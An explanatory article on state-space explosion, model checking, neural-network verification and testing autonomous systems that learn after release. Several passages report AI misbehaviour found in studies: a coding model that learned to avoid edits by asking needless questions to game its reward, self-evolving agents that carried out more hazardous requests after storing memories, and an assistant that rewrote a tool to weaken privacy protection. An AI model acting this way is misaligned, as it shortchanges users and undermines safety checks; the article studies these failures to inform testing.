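# State-space explosion and when testing is sufficient for autonomous systems that learn

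## What is a state space, and why can it not be tested in full?

State-space explosion is the rapid growth in the number of a system's possible states as designers add sensors, components or memory, or as users put it in more varied conditions. Each addition multiplies the number of states, so there are soon too many for testers to try one by one. The term comes from model checking, a technique of the early 1980s for examining every state that a computer program or circuit can reach. Engineers now also use the term for autonomous systems, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and military drones, which choose their own actions with little or no human control. Many of these systems rely partly on machine learning, in which software adjusts its numerical parameters to fit example data, and some keep learning after release. Their makers, buyers and regulators must still decide when they have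 been tested enough.

### The basic terms

A state is everything about a system and its surroundings that, together with the next input, determines what the system does next. For a robot that carries parcels along pavements, the state includes its position and speed, its battery charge, the people and vehicles nearby, any stored information about the street, and the parameters of its learned software. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) divides an agent's state into its perception of the World and the condition of its Self, meaning its hardware, software and knowledge. A tester also has to include the actual surroundings, because a pedestrian the camera misses can still step in front of the robot. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in.

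The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the system is permitted to work, such as dry pavements in one town during daylight. Makers of driverless cars call it the "operational design domain", which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes as the environmental, road and technical limits of a vehicle's normal operation. The domain determines what the maker promises, but only partly determines the conditions the robot will meet. For example, a robot permitted to work only in dry weather may still be caught in rain.

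The glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification assesses how well a system meets a specified requirement, such as stopping half a metre short of any obstacle. Validation assesses whether the system meets its user's need, in the most realistic surroundings the testers can arrange. A delivery robot could pass verification on stopping distance but fail validation because it also stops for drifting leaves and never delivers a parcel.

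Coverage is the share of a defined set of conditions or behaviours that the tests have exercised. The figure depends on how testers define the set. A team that defines it as four kinds of street can quickly reach 100 per cent. For ordinary software, programmers have long measured the share of statements or branches in the code that their tests execute. Sifakis sees no meaningful equivalent for learned software, because a test suite may activate every artificial neuron in a network and still miss the traffic situations that matter for safety. The Department of Defense warns its testers that high code coverage does not necessarily mean the whole machine has been tested adequately.

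Finally, a test needs an oracle, which is a way to judge whether the outcome is right. Li and colleagues check the vehicles' recorded positions and speeds against written conditions, such as the absence of a collision, and get a pass or a fail for each. This works when numbers are enough to judge the outcome. Sifakis notes that the verdict on language output often depends on a person's interpretation, and two evaluators may disagree. Numerical oracles can also mislead. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car passes because it meets a green light at a speed and distance that let it drive straight through, but a reckless autopilot would pass the same test.

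### The arithmetic of the explosion

Suppose the testers of the delivery robot describe a street by answering yes or no to whether each of ten conditions is present: rain, darkness, icy pavement, a pedestrian nearby, a dog nearby, a bicycle nearby, an obstacle in the path, a low battery, a lost satellite signal and a dirty camera lens. Each condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions give 2^10, or 1,024.

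| What the tests vary | Number of cases | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yes/no conditions | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 yes/no conditions | about 1.05 million | 12 days |
| 30 yes/no conditions | about 1.07 billion | 34 years |
| 40 yes/no conditions | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 10 possible events at each of 20 steps | 10^20 | 3 trillion years |

A thousand robots working in parallel would cut the 34 years to about 12 days, but adding ten more yes/no conditions would bring the time back up to 34 years. The table also understates the testing time, because pedestrians appear at many distances and speeds and a realistic trial lasts longer than a second. However, some combinations cannot occur or lie outside the operating domain, so the true number of cases is smaller than the product. Even so, with thirty or forty conditions, testers could rule out 99 per cent of the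 cases and still have far too many to test.

The last row of the table counts histories. A robot with memory may act differently at the twentieth step depending on what happened in the previous nineteen. If ten events are possible at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences.

A robotics experiment shows that order and timing affect results. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) is a benchmark for learned robot policies, the software that turns camera images into movements. It tested three policies on 1,000 cases each under three conditions: with the original camera view, with a shifted view from the start, and with the same shift partway through the task. All three policies did better when the shift came partway than when they started with it, apparently because they had already made progress in the familiar view. Yet in 84 instances, a policy succeeded in the original view and in the shifted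 view but failed when the view changed partway. Testing the two views separately would have missed these failures. Each policy was run only once per case and condition, for a total of 9,000 runs, so chance may account for some of the 84.

### From model checking to autonomous systems

Researchers in the United States and France independently published the founding papers on model checking in 1981. *Model Checking*, the joint paper by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis for their 2007 Turing Award, describes the procedure. An engineer writes a finite model of the system, a graph whose points are states and whose arrows are the possible steps between them. The engineer then writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens always, eventually or never. For the delivery robot, the requirement might be that the wheels never turn while the parcel hatch is open. A program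 then searches the graph for a path that violates the requirement and, if it finds one, prints it as a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, the requirement holds in every state of the model.

For one widely used temporal logic, the running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph and the length of the requirement, but the graph can be very large. When n processes run side by side and each has m states, the system may have m^n states, so ten modules with ten states each can produce ten billion. A counter with n binary digits has 2^n states. Clarke and colleagues estimate that plain enumeration can handle about a million states, roughly the number that twenty yes/no variables produce. Real hardware has far more. In the lecture slides *State explosion*, Tripakis (2019) gives the example of the smallest cache memory in one core of a common processor, whose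 64 kilobytes alone can hold about 2^512,000 different contents.

Researchers have since found compact ways to represent huge sets of states and to leave out irrelevant detail, and they have checked some systems with astronomically many states. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the explosion is unavoidable in the worst case. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, reported that such formal methods still faced fairly tight limits on the size of state space they could handle. A completed search also checks only the model, so its result applies to the machine only as far as the model resembles it.

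Testers of an autonomous system usually have no complete model to search, and each state they examine requires a run on a test track or in a simulator. The explosion therefore limits how many states people can try, whereas in model checking it limits how many a computer can enumerate. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) put the "exploding state space" first among the general challenges of testing autonomy. On their account, the number of states multiplies with the combinations of current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible courses of action. Testers cannot list the courses of action beforehand, because an autonomous system works out candidate actions for itself instead of choosing from a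 fixed list. The number of combinations grows faster still when a machine shares perception or planning with a human partner.

The IDA researchers use anti-lock brakes as a contrast. An anti-lock system also decides whether to pump the brakes without consulting the driver, but it only compares a reading from a well-understood sensor with a threshold. Its state space has few dimensions, so established testing methods work. The researchers put smart cruise control and hands-free parking in the same class. They expected cars to move out of that class gradually, as manufacturers added sensors and let software combine their readings to steer, accelerate and brake. On this view, a tester learns much more from the number of interacting factors in a system than from the word "autonomous".

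Sparrow and colleagues hold that testers can never try even a representative sample of the combinations. The number of combinations alone does not establish this, because a pollster who can choose respondents at random needs about as many in a country of 300 million people as in one of three million. A separate observation in the same report does support the claim, namely that the relevant distributions for autonomous systems are likely to be unknown. Nobody can say how often a fielded machine will meet each combination, and an enemy may set out to produce the rare ones. Sparrow and colleagues add that the systems' response to changing inputs is too nonlinear for standard designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage, and that it is hard even to predict which states a system may reach if it learns after fielding.

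Seven years later, the Department of Defense gave its testers a guidebook that lists what can vary. Weather variables include temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, winds, currents, sun angle and visibility. Terrain variables include vegetation, structures, elevation, obstacles, the make-up and hardness of the surface, snow and ice, colours, and the absorption or loss of heat. The background may contain vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, bystanders, intruders, friendly forces with no part in the mission, and radio traffic. Adversaries and teammates add more variables, and all of these can appear in different quantities, at different distances and with different timing. The guidebook estimates that the conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions to trillions.

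That estimate is, if anything, low. If each of the 25 weather, terrain and background items took only three values, there would already be about 850 billion combinations, without counting an adversary's actions or sequences. The guidebook also includes only input conditions in its "state space". If the contents of the machine's memory were included, the total would have no useful upper limit.

### Why size alone is not the obstacle

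A pendulum has infinitely many states, since its angle and speed can take any value within a range. It can still be tested because its behaviour changes smoothly from one state to the next. If the bob is released from 10 degrees and then from 11, the swing from 10.5 will fall between the two, so a few trials give information about infinitely many others.

The computer scientist David Parnas made this central to his argument about software when he resigned from an advisory panel on the planned American missile shield. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained that engineers could trust analog machinery because continuous functions describe it, so small changes in input cause correspondingly small changes in output, with "no hidden surprises". Early digital devices lacked that continuity but had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware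 has enormous numbers of states, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits that engineers can each analyse and test exhaustively. Software lacks both the continuity and the repetition, and it has orders of magnitude more states than the non-repeating parts of a computer.

Learned software fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so a small enough change in the image produces a small change in the output, but testers usually do not know how small the change must be. The output can rise steeply between two images that look identical to a person. The last step is also often a choice between distinct actions, such as braking or carrying on, and a tiny difference in score can change which one is chosen. To apply a test result from one state to its neighbours, a tester needs a known limit on how fast the behaviour can change, and continuity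 alone does not provide one.

Such inferences can fail badly for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a verbal instruction and produce robot movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that even small changes to a scene could drastically reduce performance. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position reduced it most, while changes to lighting and background had less effect.

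*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six models under the same kinds of alteration. Average success was 58 per cent under camera changes and 60 per cent under changes to the robot. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which scored best on the unaltered tasks, dropped to 74 per cent overall and to 40 per cent under camera changes. OpenPI, which several models had beaten on the unaltered tasks, came first with 85 per cent.

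*Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) shows that moving the camera can make a policy act differently even when the physical state stays the same.

These percentages are averages over many altered scenes. They show that success in the original scene does not transfer reliably, but they do not show how abruptly behaviour changes between two nearly identical scenes. They also suggest that behaviour changes more smoothly with some factors than with others. At least for models of this kind, a tester has better grounds for extrapolating from one level of lighting to another than from one camera angle to another.

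Testers of driverless cars have usually extrapolated from harder tests to easier ones, assuming that a car that copes with a narrow gap in traffic should cope with a wide one. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if passing a harder test implies passing the easier ones, and "determinate" if completing a manoeuvre from one state implies that it can also complete the manoeuvre from every intermediate state along the way. Most testing methods assume both properties, but most of the eight openly available autopilots the researchers tested failed to satisfy them. As Sifakis observes, a vehicle that negotiates a complex intersection may therefore still fail at a simpler one. This means testers can no longer infer from a pass on the worst case that the vehicle would pass the other cases.

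Testers therefore need a reason to treat one case as representative of others. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. They write that established methods require a space of behaviour that testers can partition, parameterise or otherwise bound well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though testers need not list every behaviour in advance. In their analysis, this condition holds less well for AI agents because they select their own sources of information, act through tools and keep memories between sessions.

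### What testing can show

Even machines far simpler than these cannot be tested exhaustively. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, which had 2^54 possible pairs of inputs. A single multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

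The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones they would ask for. Sampling might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's corollary, that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, became the best-known sentence in the field. He made the same argument more briefly in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969: there are too many possible inputs to demonstrate correctness by sampling, so a proof must rest on the text of the program.

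One collision disproves the claim that the delivery robot never hits a pedestrian, but a million safe journeys do not prove it, because the robot could still hit someone on the next. Testing can, however, show the absence of faults when the state space is small. A team that runs all 1,024 combinations with a dependable oracle has shown that none of them produces a fault, provided that nothing outside the ten conditions affects the outcome. A robot with a memory and a camera does not meet this requirement, because what it remembers and sees also affects what it does.

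Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Learned software has little of the structure he had in mind, because its behaviour comes from trained parameters rather than readable steps written by a programmer. Researchers have proved limited properties of neural networks, such as that a network's answer stays the same under specified small changes to one input. Sifakis considers such results too narrow to verify the safety of a complete system. Sparrow and colleagues also refuse to rely on black-box tests, and ask for instruments that record what happens inside the machine as it perceives, reasons and selects an action.

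For systems like these, "verified" can mean that stated evidence shows, to a stated confidence, that the system meets a requirement within its operating domain. It can seldom mean that the system is free of faults. "The robot is safe" is too vague to qualify. A claim that could qualify is specific enough for a critic to dispute each term, such as "on dry pavements in this town, the present version strikes a pedestrian less than once in 100,000 kilometres, with 95 per cent confidence".

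Engineers accept claims of this type about explosives. Sparrow and colleagues note that the US military fields weapons containing explosives after analyses have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. No feasible number of tests could establish these figures on their own. Engineers are confident in them because they combine the tests with an understanding of how the device works, and they understand learned software much less well.

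## What changes when the system keeps learning?

The sample claim about the delivery robot covered only "the present version", meaning the robot between one learning update and the next. That phrase would be unnecessary if the robot never updated, but a robot that updates after every delivery may go through several hundred versions before the testers write up their results, and they will have tested only the first.

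### Frozen systems, batch updates and learning in operation

A frozen system is a trained system whose learned parameters no longer change. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI, reports that since 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning, and that makers generally freeze each device at that point. China's medical regulator, the NMPA, does not allow devices to learn while in use. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the algorithm must always give the same result for the same input.

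Other developers update their systems in batches. They collect experience from many machines, retrain the model, test the new version and then send it out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this cycle for the company's driverless cars, whose retrained models must pass through simulation and then the company's safety framework. Before releasing a safety-relevant software update, the company repeats the analysis it first used to judge the cars ready, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). An automated system updates the cars' maps continuously rather than in batches.

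A locked medical device can also receive batch updates. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the old one.

Batches can be just hours apart. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after checking it against a set of tests. For Tab, a model that suggests edits as a programmer types, Cursor reported needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

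A system learns in operation when its own experience changes its behaviour after release, without a developer testing each change first. A robot vacuum cleaner does this in a modest way when it stores a floor plan of its owner's home. The Department of Defense guidebook calls learning in operation "dynamic learning" and described it in 2025 as not yet widespread. Examples are easier to find in software. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures and tools between tasks.

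The word "frozen" usually refers only to a system's parameters. An assistant with frozen parameters can still learn in operation if it writes notes during one task and reads them during a later one. A tester therefore has to ask about everything that persists between tasks to determine whether a system keeps learning.

### The update rule

Let x(t) be the input a system receives at step t, m(t) the contents of its memory and θ(t) its learned parameters. Its behaviour y(t) is then a function of all three:

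y(t) = f(x(t), m(t), θ(t))

After acting, the system gets some feedback r(t), such as whether the parcel arrived. An update rule U then produces the memory and parameters for the next step:

(m(t+1), θ(t+1)) = U(m(t), θ(t), x(t), y(t), r(t))

In a frozen system, U does not change θ. With batch updates, θ stays constant until the developer replaces it. In a system that learns in operation, U runs while the system is in use and may change m, θ or both. Das and colleagues divide U into a step that logs lessons from recent tasks and a step that writes them into the assistant's instructions, memory or tools.

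A test supplies an input x and observes the behaviour at one setting of m and θ. If either m or θ changes, the same input may produce different behaviour. The FDA warned in a 2019 discussion paper that, for the same inputs, a continuously learning algorithm may give a different output from the one the agency initially cleared.

The same applies to failure rates. Let p(m, θ) be the chance that the robot fails on a delivery drawn at random from its operating domain. Tests before release estimate p only for the first version. Suppose the requirement allows one failure in 1,000 deliveries and the first version fails once in 2,000. The robot still meets the requirement if updates raise p by no more than 1 in 2,000 in total. To rely on this margin, testers need a limit on how much the updates can raise p, and passing tests on the first version does not provide that limit.

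The parameters and memory in the same equations can also be treated as part of the system's state. A learning robot is then a fixed machine, with an unchanging f and U, that moves through a very large state space. Testers could in principle examine U itself by giving a copy of the robot a series of experiences and checking what it has become. Similarly, the guidebook says that testing must evaluate a system's ability to adapt effectively during operation. But each trial of U covers a whole history of experiences, and the number of possible histories multiplies with every step.

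### What grows

As a robot learns, it reaches more parameter settings that nobody has tested, although the number of possible settings stays the same. Suppose its network has a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits. The parameters then have 2^16,000,000 possible settings, whether or not the robot keeps learning. A frozen robot stays at the setting that was tested, but a learning robot may have passed through 1,001 settings after 1,000 updates, of which the testers examined only one.

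The state space grows when learning adds something new to the system's memory. Suppose the robot remembers one yes/no fact about each site it visits, such as whether the gate sticks. Its memory has two possible contents after one site, 1,024 after ten, and 2^n after n. The robot's storage capacity limits this growth, but the limit is too high to help a tester.

Testers who wanted to approve every possible memory of 20 sites in advance would have to examine about a million. A single robot reaches only 20 new memory contents on its rounds, one after each site. Testing only the versions that arise therefore takes far less work, but it cannot begin until the robot is in use.

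Learning can also make the robots in a fleet differ from one another. When a hundred identical robots are released, a test result for one applies to all. If they then learn separately, each becomes a different system for testing purposes. After each robot has worked at 20 sites, the fleet may have passed through 2,000 memory contents, and a fault that one robot has acquired may not appear in the other 99.

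In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) advised the Department of Defense not to pursue systems that learn continuously in the field. They recommended that machines instead record novel experiences for periodic batch retraining, so that people can check the data, test the result and share it across the fleet. The whole fleet then runs one version at a time, but no machine benefits from another's experience until the next update.

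New skills enlarge the space too, because an agent can combine each one with those it already has. If an agent has ten skills and can use any of them at each of five steps, it has 100,000 possible plans. An eleventh skill raises the number to 161,051. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks in AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that agents that modify themselves may acquire capabilities outside their original design scope. Testers may then have no written requirement for the new behaviour, and so no way to tell a pass from a failure.

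### Drift and forgetting

The guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen tree branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible. Testers would need to judge whether it was appropriate and how it would affect missions over other brown ground.

A small model with invented numbers shows how a single experience could do this. Suppose the vehicle scores each surface by the formula

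score = a × brown + b × firm

where "brown" and "firm" are each 1 or 0, and drives on if the score is above 0.5. Its training has left a at 0 and b at 1. A pile of branches looks brown and firm, so it scores 1, and the vehicle drives onto it and gets stuck. The right score would have been 0. A common learning rule subtracts a fraction of the error, here 0.3, from each weight that contributed, which leaves a at −0.3 and b at 0.7. A firm grey road now scores 0.7, and the vehicle still takes it. A firm dirt track scores 0.4, and the vehicle refuses it.

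Testers who repeated their trials on grey roads would not notice the mistake. The vehicle is also unlikely to correct it by itself, because it no longer drives on dirt tracks and so gets no evidence that they can support its weight.

Engineers call a gradual change of this type drift, which the guidebook describes as movement away from needed performance over time in some conditions. A related problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. It happens because a neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks. For a small update with step size s, the error on an old task changes by approximately

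−s × (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the directions in parameter space that increase the error on the old and the new task fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, the product in brackets is positive, and practice on the new task also helps with the old one. If they oppose each other, every improvement on the new task makes the old one worse.

According to the guidebook, such adaptation may eventually replace nearly all of a component's initial training. The risk is greater when everyday use does not cover the full range of situations, because the component can lose its training for rare but important ones. A delivery robot that learns all summer on dry pavements may lose much of what it knew about ice. Ordinary use would then have made its winter test results out of date.

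Cursor's developers have seen drift in one of their products, Composer. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing falls steeply if nobody intervenes. They noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Like the vehicle that avoids brown ground, Composer reduced one kind of failure by not doing part of its job. A test that counted only bad edits or stuck vehicles would show an improvement in both cases.

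### Experiments on agents with lasting memory

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In one experiment, language models planned the actions of a household robot in a simulator. Each agent did harmless chores and stored short lessons from them, such as locating an object before trying to use it. For each new task, it retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout. The researchers then gave the agents a separate set of 269 hazardous requests and measured how many they carried out.

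Memories make an agent's prompt longer, and a longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour. The researchers therefore also ran a control in which they removed the memories and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount.

| Model | Before learning | Longer instructions, no memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 26.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
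| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 16.0% | 24.5% |

*Share of hazardous household requests that the agents carried out, from Zhao and colleagues.*

Some of the differences are small. The rise for Qwen3-235B amounts to seven requests out of 269, which chance could explain. The consistency across models is more persuasive, because all five became less safe with memories and stayed near or below their starting point in the control. In a companion experiment, the agents built their memories beforehand from a fixed set of tasks. Seven models took three safety tests each, and the unsafe rate rose in all 21 comparisons.

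Part of the increase comes from better formatting rather than a greater willingness to do harm. Annotators examined cases in which household agents that learned as they worked had turned from safe to unsafe, and attributed 18 to 39 per cent of them, depending on the model, to formatting. In these cases, the agent had previously failed to produce a usable plan and learned from its memories how to lay one out. In most of the remaining cases, the lessons supplied steps that were harmless in the original chore but dangerous in the new one, or made the agent more likely to carry on with a task it should have refused. Either way, the tester faces the same difficulty, because the first version handled the request safely and a later version did not.

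The unsafe rates rose early and then levelled off above their starting levels. In a longer run of more than 800 website tasks, one model's rate went from about 52 to just over 55 per cent, which is only about 20 more failures on a test of 657 cases.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a far larger change in a coding agent. Its success rate on harmful programming requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent once it could consult strategies from its earlier work.

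These results weaken one of Porter and colleagues' arguments against continuous learning, that it would achieve little because it needs too much data. Their example was a set of OpenAI game-playing programs that needed 10,000 years of play to reach a level that typically takes a person 10,000 hours. A machine in the field gains experience only as fast as events happen. The data problem applies to methods that adjust a network's parameters in many small steps, but an agent that stores written lessons can behave differently after a single task. This strengthens their other argument, that continuous change calls for continuous testing.

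Das and colleagues compared each learning assistant with a copy that never updated. The assistants worked with the email, calendar, health and financial records of a fictional user. In each of 48 sequences, an assistant first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could revise its instructions, its tools or how it handled memory. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both the assistant and its copy five more tasks. This made 720 tests across three language models. The learning assistants completed 47 per cent of them and the copies 36 per cent, so learning helped.

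Learning also caused safety failures. One assistant rewrote a tool so that it removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default. The learners broke a safety rule in 316 of the 720 tests and the twins in none. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the learner would fail. Across all 3,435 candidate tests from that search, the learners failed 1,105 (32 per cent) and the twins 833 (24 per cent). Even this larger set is likely to favour the twins, since the search kept rewriting tasks to find failures that only the learner would make.

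In the larger set, a tester who used the twin's result to predict the learner's would have been wrong in 756 of 3,435 cases, or 22 per cent. Only the learner failed in 514 of these cases, and only the twin failed in 242. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because such agents can act differently on two runs of the same task. The 242 cases also suggest that learning may remove failures as well as add them, so earlier failures, like earlier passes, may be out of date.

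### When learning settles down

Learning can also make a system more predictable. Many learning rules converge, meaning their updates become smaller and the behaviour settles. If the delivery robot settles after a month, tests from the second month should still apply later, and the number of untested versions matters little because they all behave nearly alike.

Whether a learned estimate settles depends partly on the size of the updates. Suppose a robot estimates how long a gate takes to open, and after each visit moves its estimate a fraction s of the way towards the time it just observed. If s is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the estimate is the ordinary average of all visits. Its typical error is the usual variation between visits divided by the square root of the number of visits, so after 100 visits it is a tenth of that variation. If s stays at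 0.1, the estimate never settles but keeps fluctuating around the true average, with a typical error of about 23 per cent of the variation between visits.

Shrinking steps make the robot slower to adapt to change. Suppose the owner installs a slower gate after 1,000 visits. The robot that averages all its visits needs another 1,000 to make up half the difference, whereas the robot with the constant step needs seven. A robot whose estimates settle permanently has largely stopped adapting, even though it was allowed to learn in operation so that it could adapt.

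Convergence also requires that the experiences keep coming from the same source. A robot that moves to a new town, or whose customers change their habits in response to it, does not meet this condition. The robot's own choices must also not cut it off from evidence it needs, as happens with the vehicle that avoids brown ground. A neural network can usually settle at many different points, so two robots that have the same experiences in a different order may end up behaving differently.

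A designer can ensure that learning only narrows a system's choice of actions by allowing it only to remove actions from an approved list. If testers have shown that no action on the list makes a delivery robot exceed walking pace, that result holds for every shorter list. But the guarantee does not cover requirements that the robot must do something. A robot that drops "go round the obstacle" from its list will still keep to walking pace, but it may never reach the customer, and one that drops "brake" may be unable to stop in time to avoid a collision.

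Forgetting is also partly avoidable. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of maintenance data from Bosch, during which 25 product configurations entered production. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without losing accuracy on the old ones, and the factory could not keep all its past data for retraining. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included simple fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration. This is good evidence that a model can keep learning for years and remain useful. However, the task was easier to control than driving or delivery, because the models only predicted maintenance needs and the changes arrived as identifiable new products.

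A system may also settle into unwanted behaviour. The household agents' rates of unsafe behaviour levelled off, but they stayed higher than before. Zhao and colleagues tried to correct this kind of change in GPT-4o by adding memories of refusals to harmful requests on the web. This removed most of the rise in unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

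## How far can testers reduce the space or search it selectively?

If a learning system needs fresh evidence after each update, testers do not have time to examine its states one at a time. They can instead prove a property for a whole set of states, treat many cases as equivalent and run only a few of them, or focus on the cases most likely to fail. Each method relies on assumptions, some of which hold for ordinary programs but often fail for learned software.

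### Proof without visiting every state

Symbolic model checkers process sets of states instead of enumerating states one by one. They use a logical formula to represent all the states that satisfy it. In a model with forty yes/no variables, the formula "the hatch is closed" represents about 550 billion states.

The program begins with a formula for the states in which the robot can start. It computes a single formula for all the states one step away, joins the two, and repeats until a step adds nothing new. The result describes every reachable state. If none of them has the hatch open and the wheels turning, the requirement holds. The limit is now the size of the formula, and some systems have no compact formula. For multiplication circuits like Dijkstra's, the formulas in the most common notation grow exponentially with the number of digits.

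Another method, abstraction with refinement, leaves out detail and restores it only where the proof needs it. Suppose the full model of the robot records 1,000 positions, 100 battery levels, whether the wheels are turning, whether the hatch is open and whether the hatch lock is on. That makes 800,000 states. The program first keeps only the wheels and the hatch, which sorts the states into four groups. It allows a step from one group to another if any state in the first has a step to any state in the second.

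The program searches the four groups and finds a path on which the hatch opens while the wheels turn. It tries to follow this path in the full model and fails, because the lock stays on whenever the wheels turn. If the robot could have followed the path, the program would have found a real fault. The false alarm arose because the simplified model ignored the lock, so the program adds the lock, searches the resulting eight groups and finds no path to the forbidden state. The simplified model contains every path of the full one, so the requirement holds for all 800,000 states.

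Proof tools for ordinary programs are in active use. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth competition between them, the largest comparison so far. Testers could use such tools on the delivery robot's hatch controller, but the robot's camera software has no readable steps to analyse, so it needs a different kind of prover.

### What provers can settle about neural networks

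A network's parameters define it completely, so a prover has an exact description of the network, but not of the environment in which it operates. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task formally. Given a network f and a set of inputs X, the prover must show that f(x) has some property for every x in X, or find a counterexample. Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires a classifier to give the same correct answer for every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount, ε.

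The prover uses the range of each input to calculate a range that must contain each output. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y1 = x1 + x2 and y2 = x1 − x2, and the next computes z = y1 + y2. Since z equals 2·x1, it lies between −2 and 2. A prover that tracks only ranges calculates that y1 and y2 can each reach 2, so it gives z an upper bound of 4.

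That bound is too loose to prove a requirement that z never exceeds 3. The prover can split the problem at x2 = 0 and bound each half separately. Both halves give an upper limit of 3, which proves the requirement. Better provers also track how each layer depends on the original inputs, so they need fewer splits. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with network size.

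Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared thirteen provers under time limits. Eleven teams took part, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on seven of the problem sets:

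| Network and property | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety of simple controllers over a whole bounded state space | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition under tiny camera movements | 466,000–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier with altered pixels | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
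| Vision transformers with altered pixels | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition with altered pixels | 905,000–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Hard cases from classifiers trained to be provable | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |

*Number of cases in each category, from Ladner and colleagues.*

The ACAS Xu networks advise an aircraft which way to turn. They have only five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers can write requirements that cover whole ranges of flight conditions. Each network has 300 neurons that can be on or off, giving about 2 × 10^90 patterns, yet the best provers settled every case within two minutes. At that speed, a developer could repeat the proofs after each update to a small network.

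Proof also works on much larger networks than it once did. In 2021, Corso, Moss and colleagues wrote in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that networks with millions of parameters were generally too large for it. Five years later, the winning tool settled all 18 cases for a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those cases altered only a single pixel. The vision transformers were harder to settle despite being about 2,000 times smaller, because their layers combine values in more complicated ways. The team behind the winning tool had proposed the set of transformer cases and removed the easy ones beforehand. Computer memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin reduced peak memory use by 34 to 39 per cent on some networks by storing the parameters across two processors, without changing the results.

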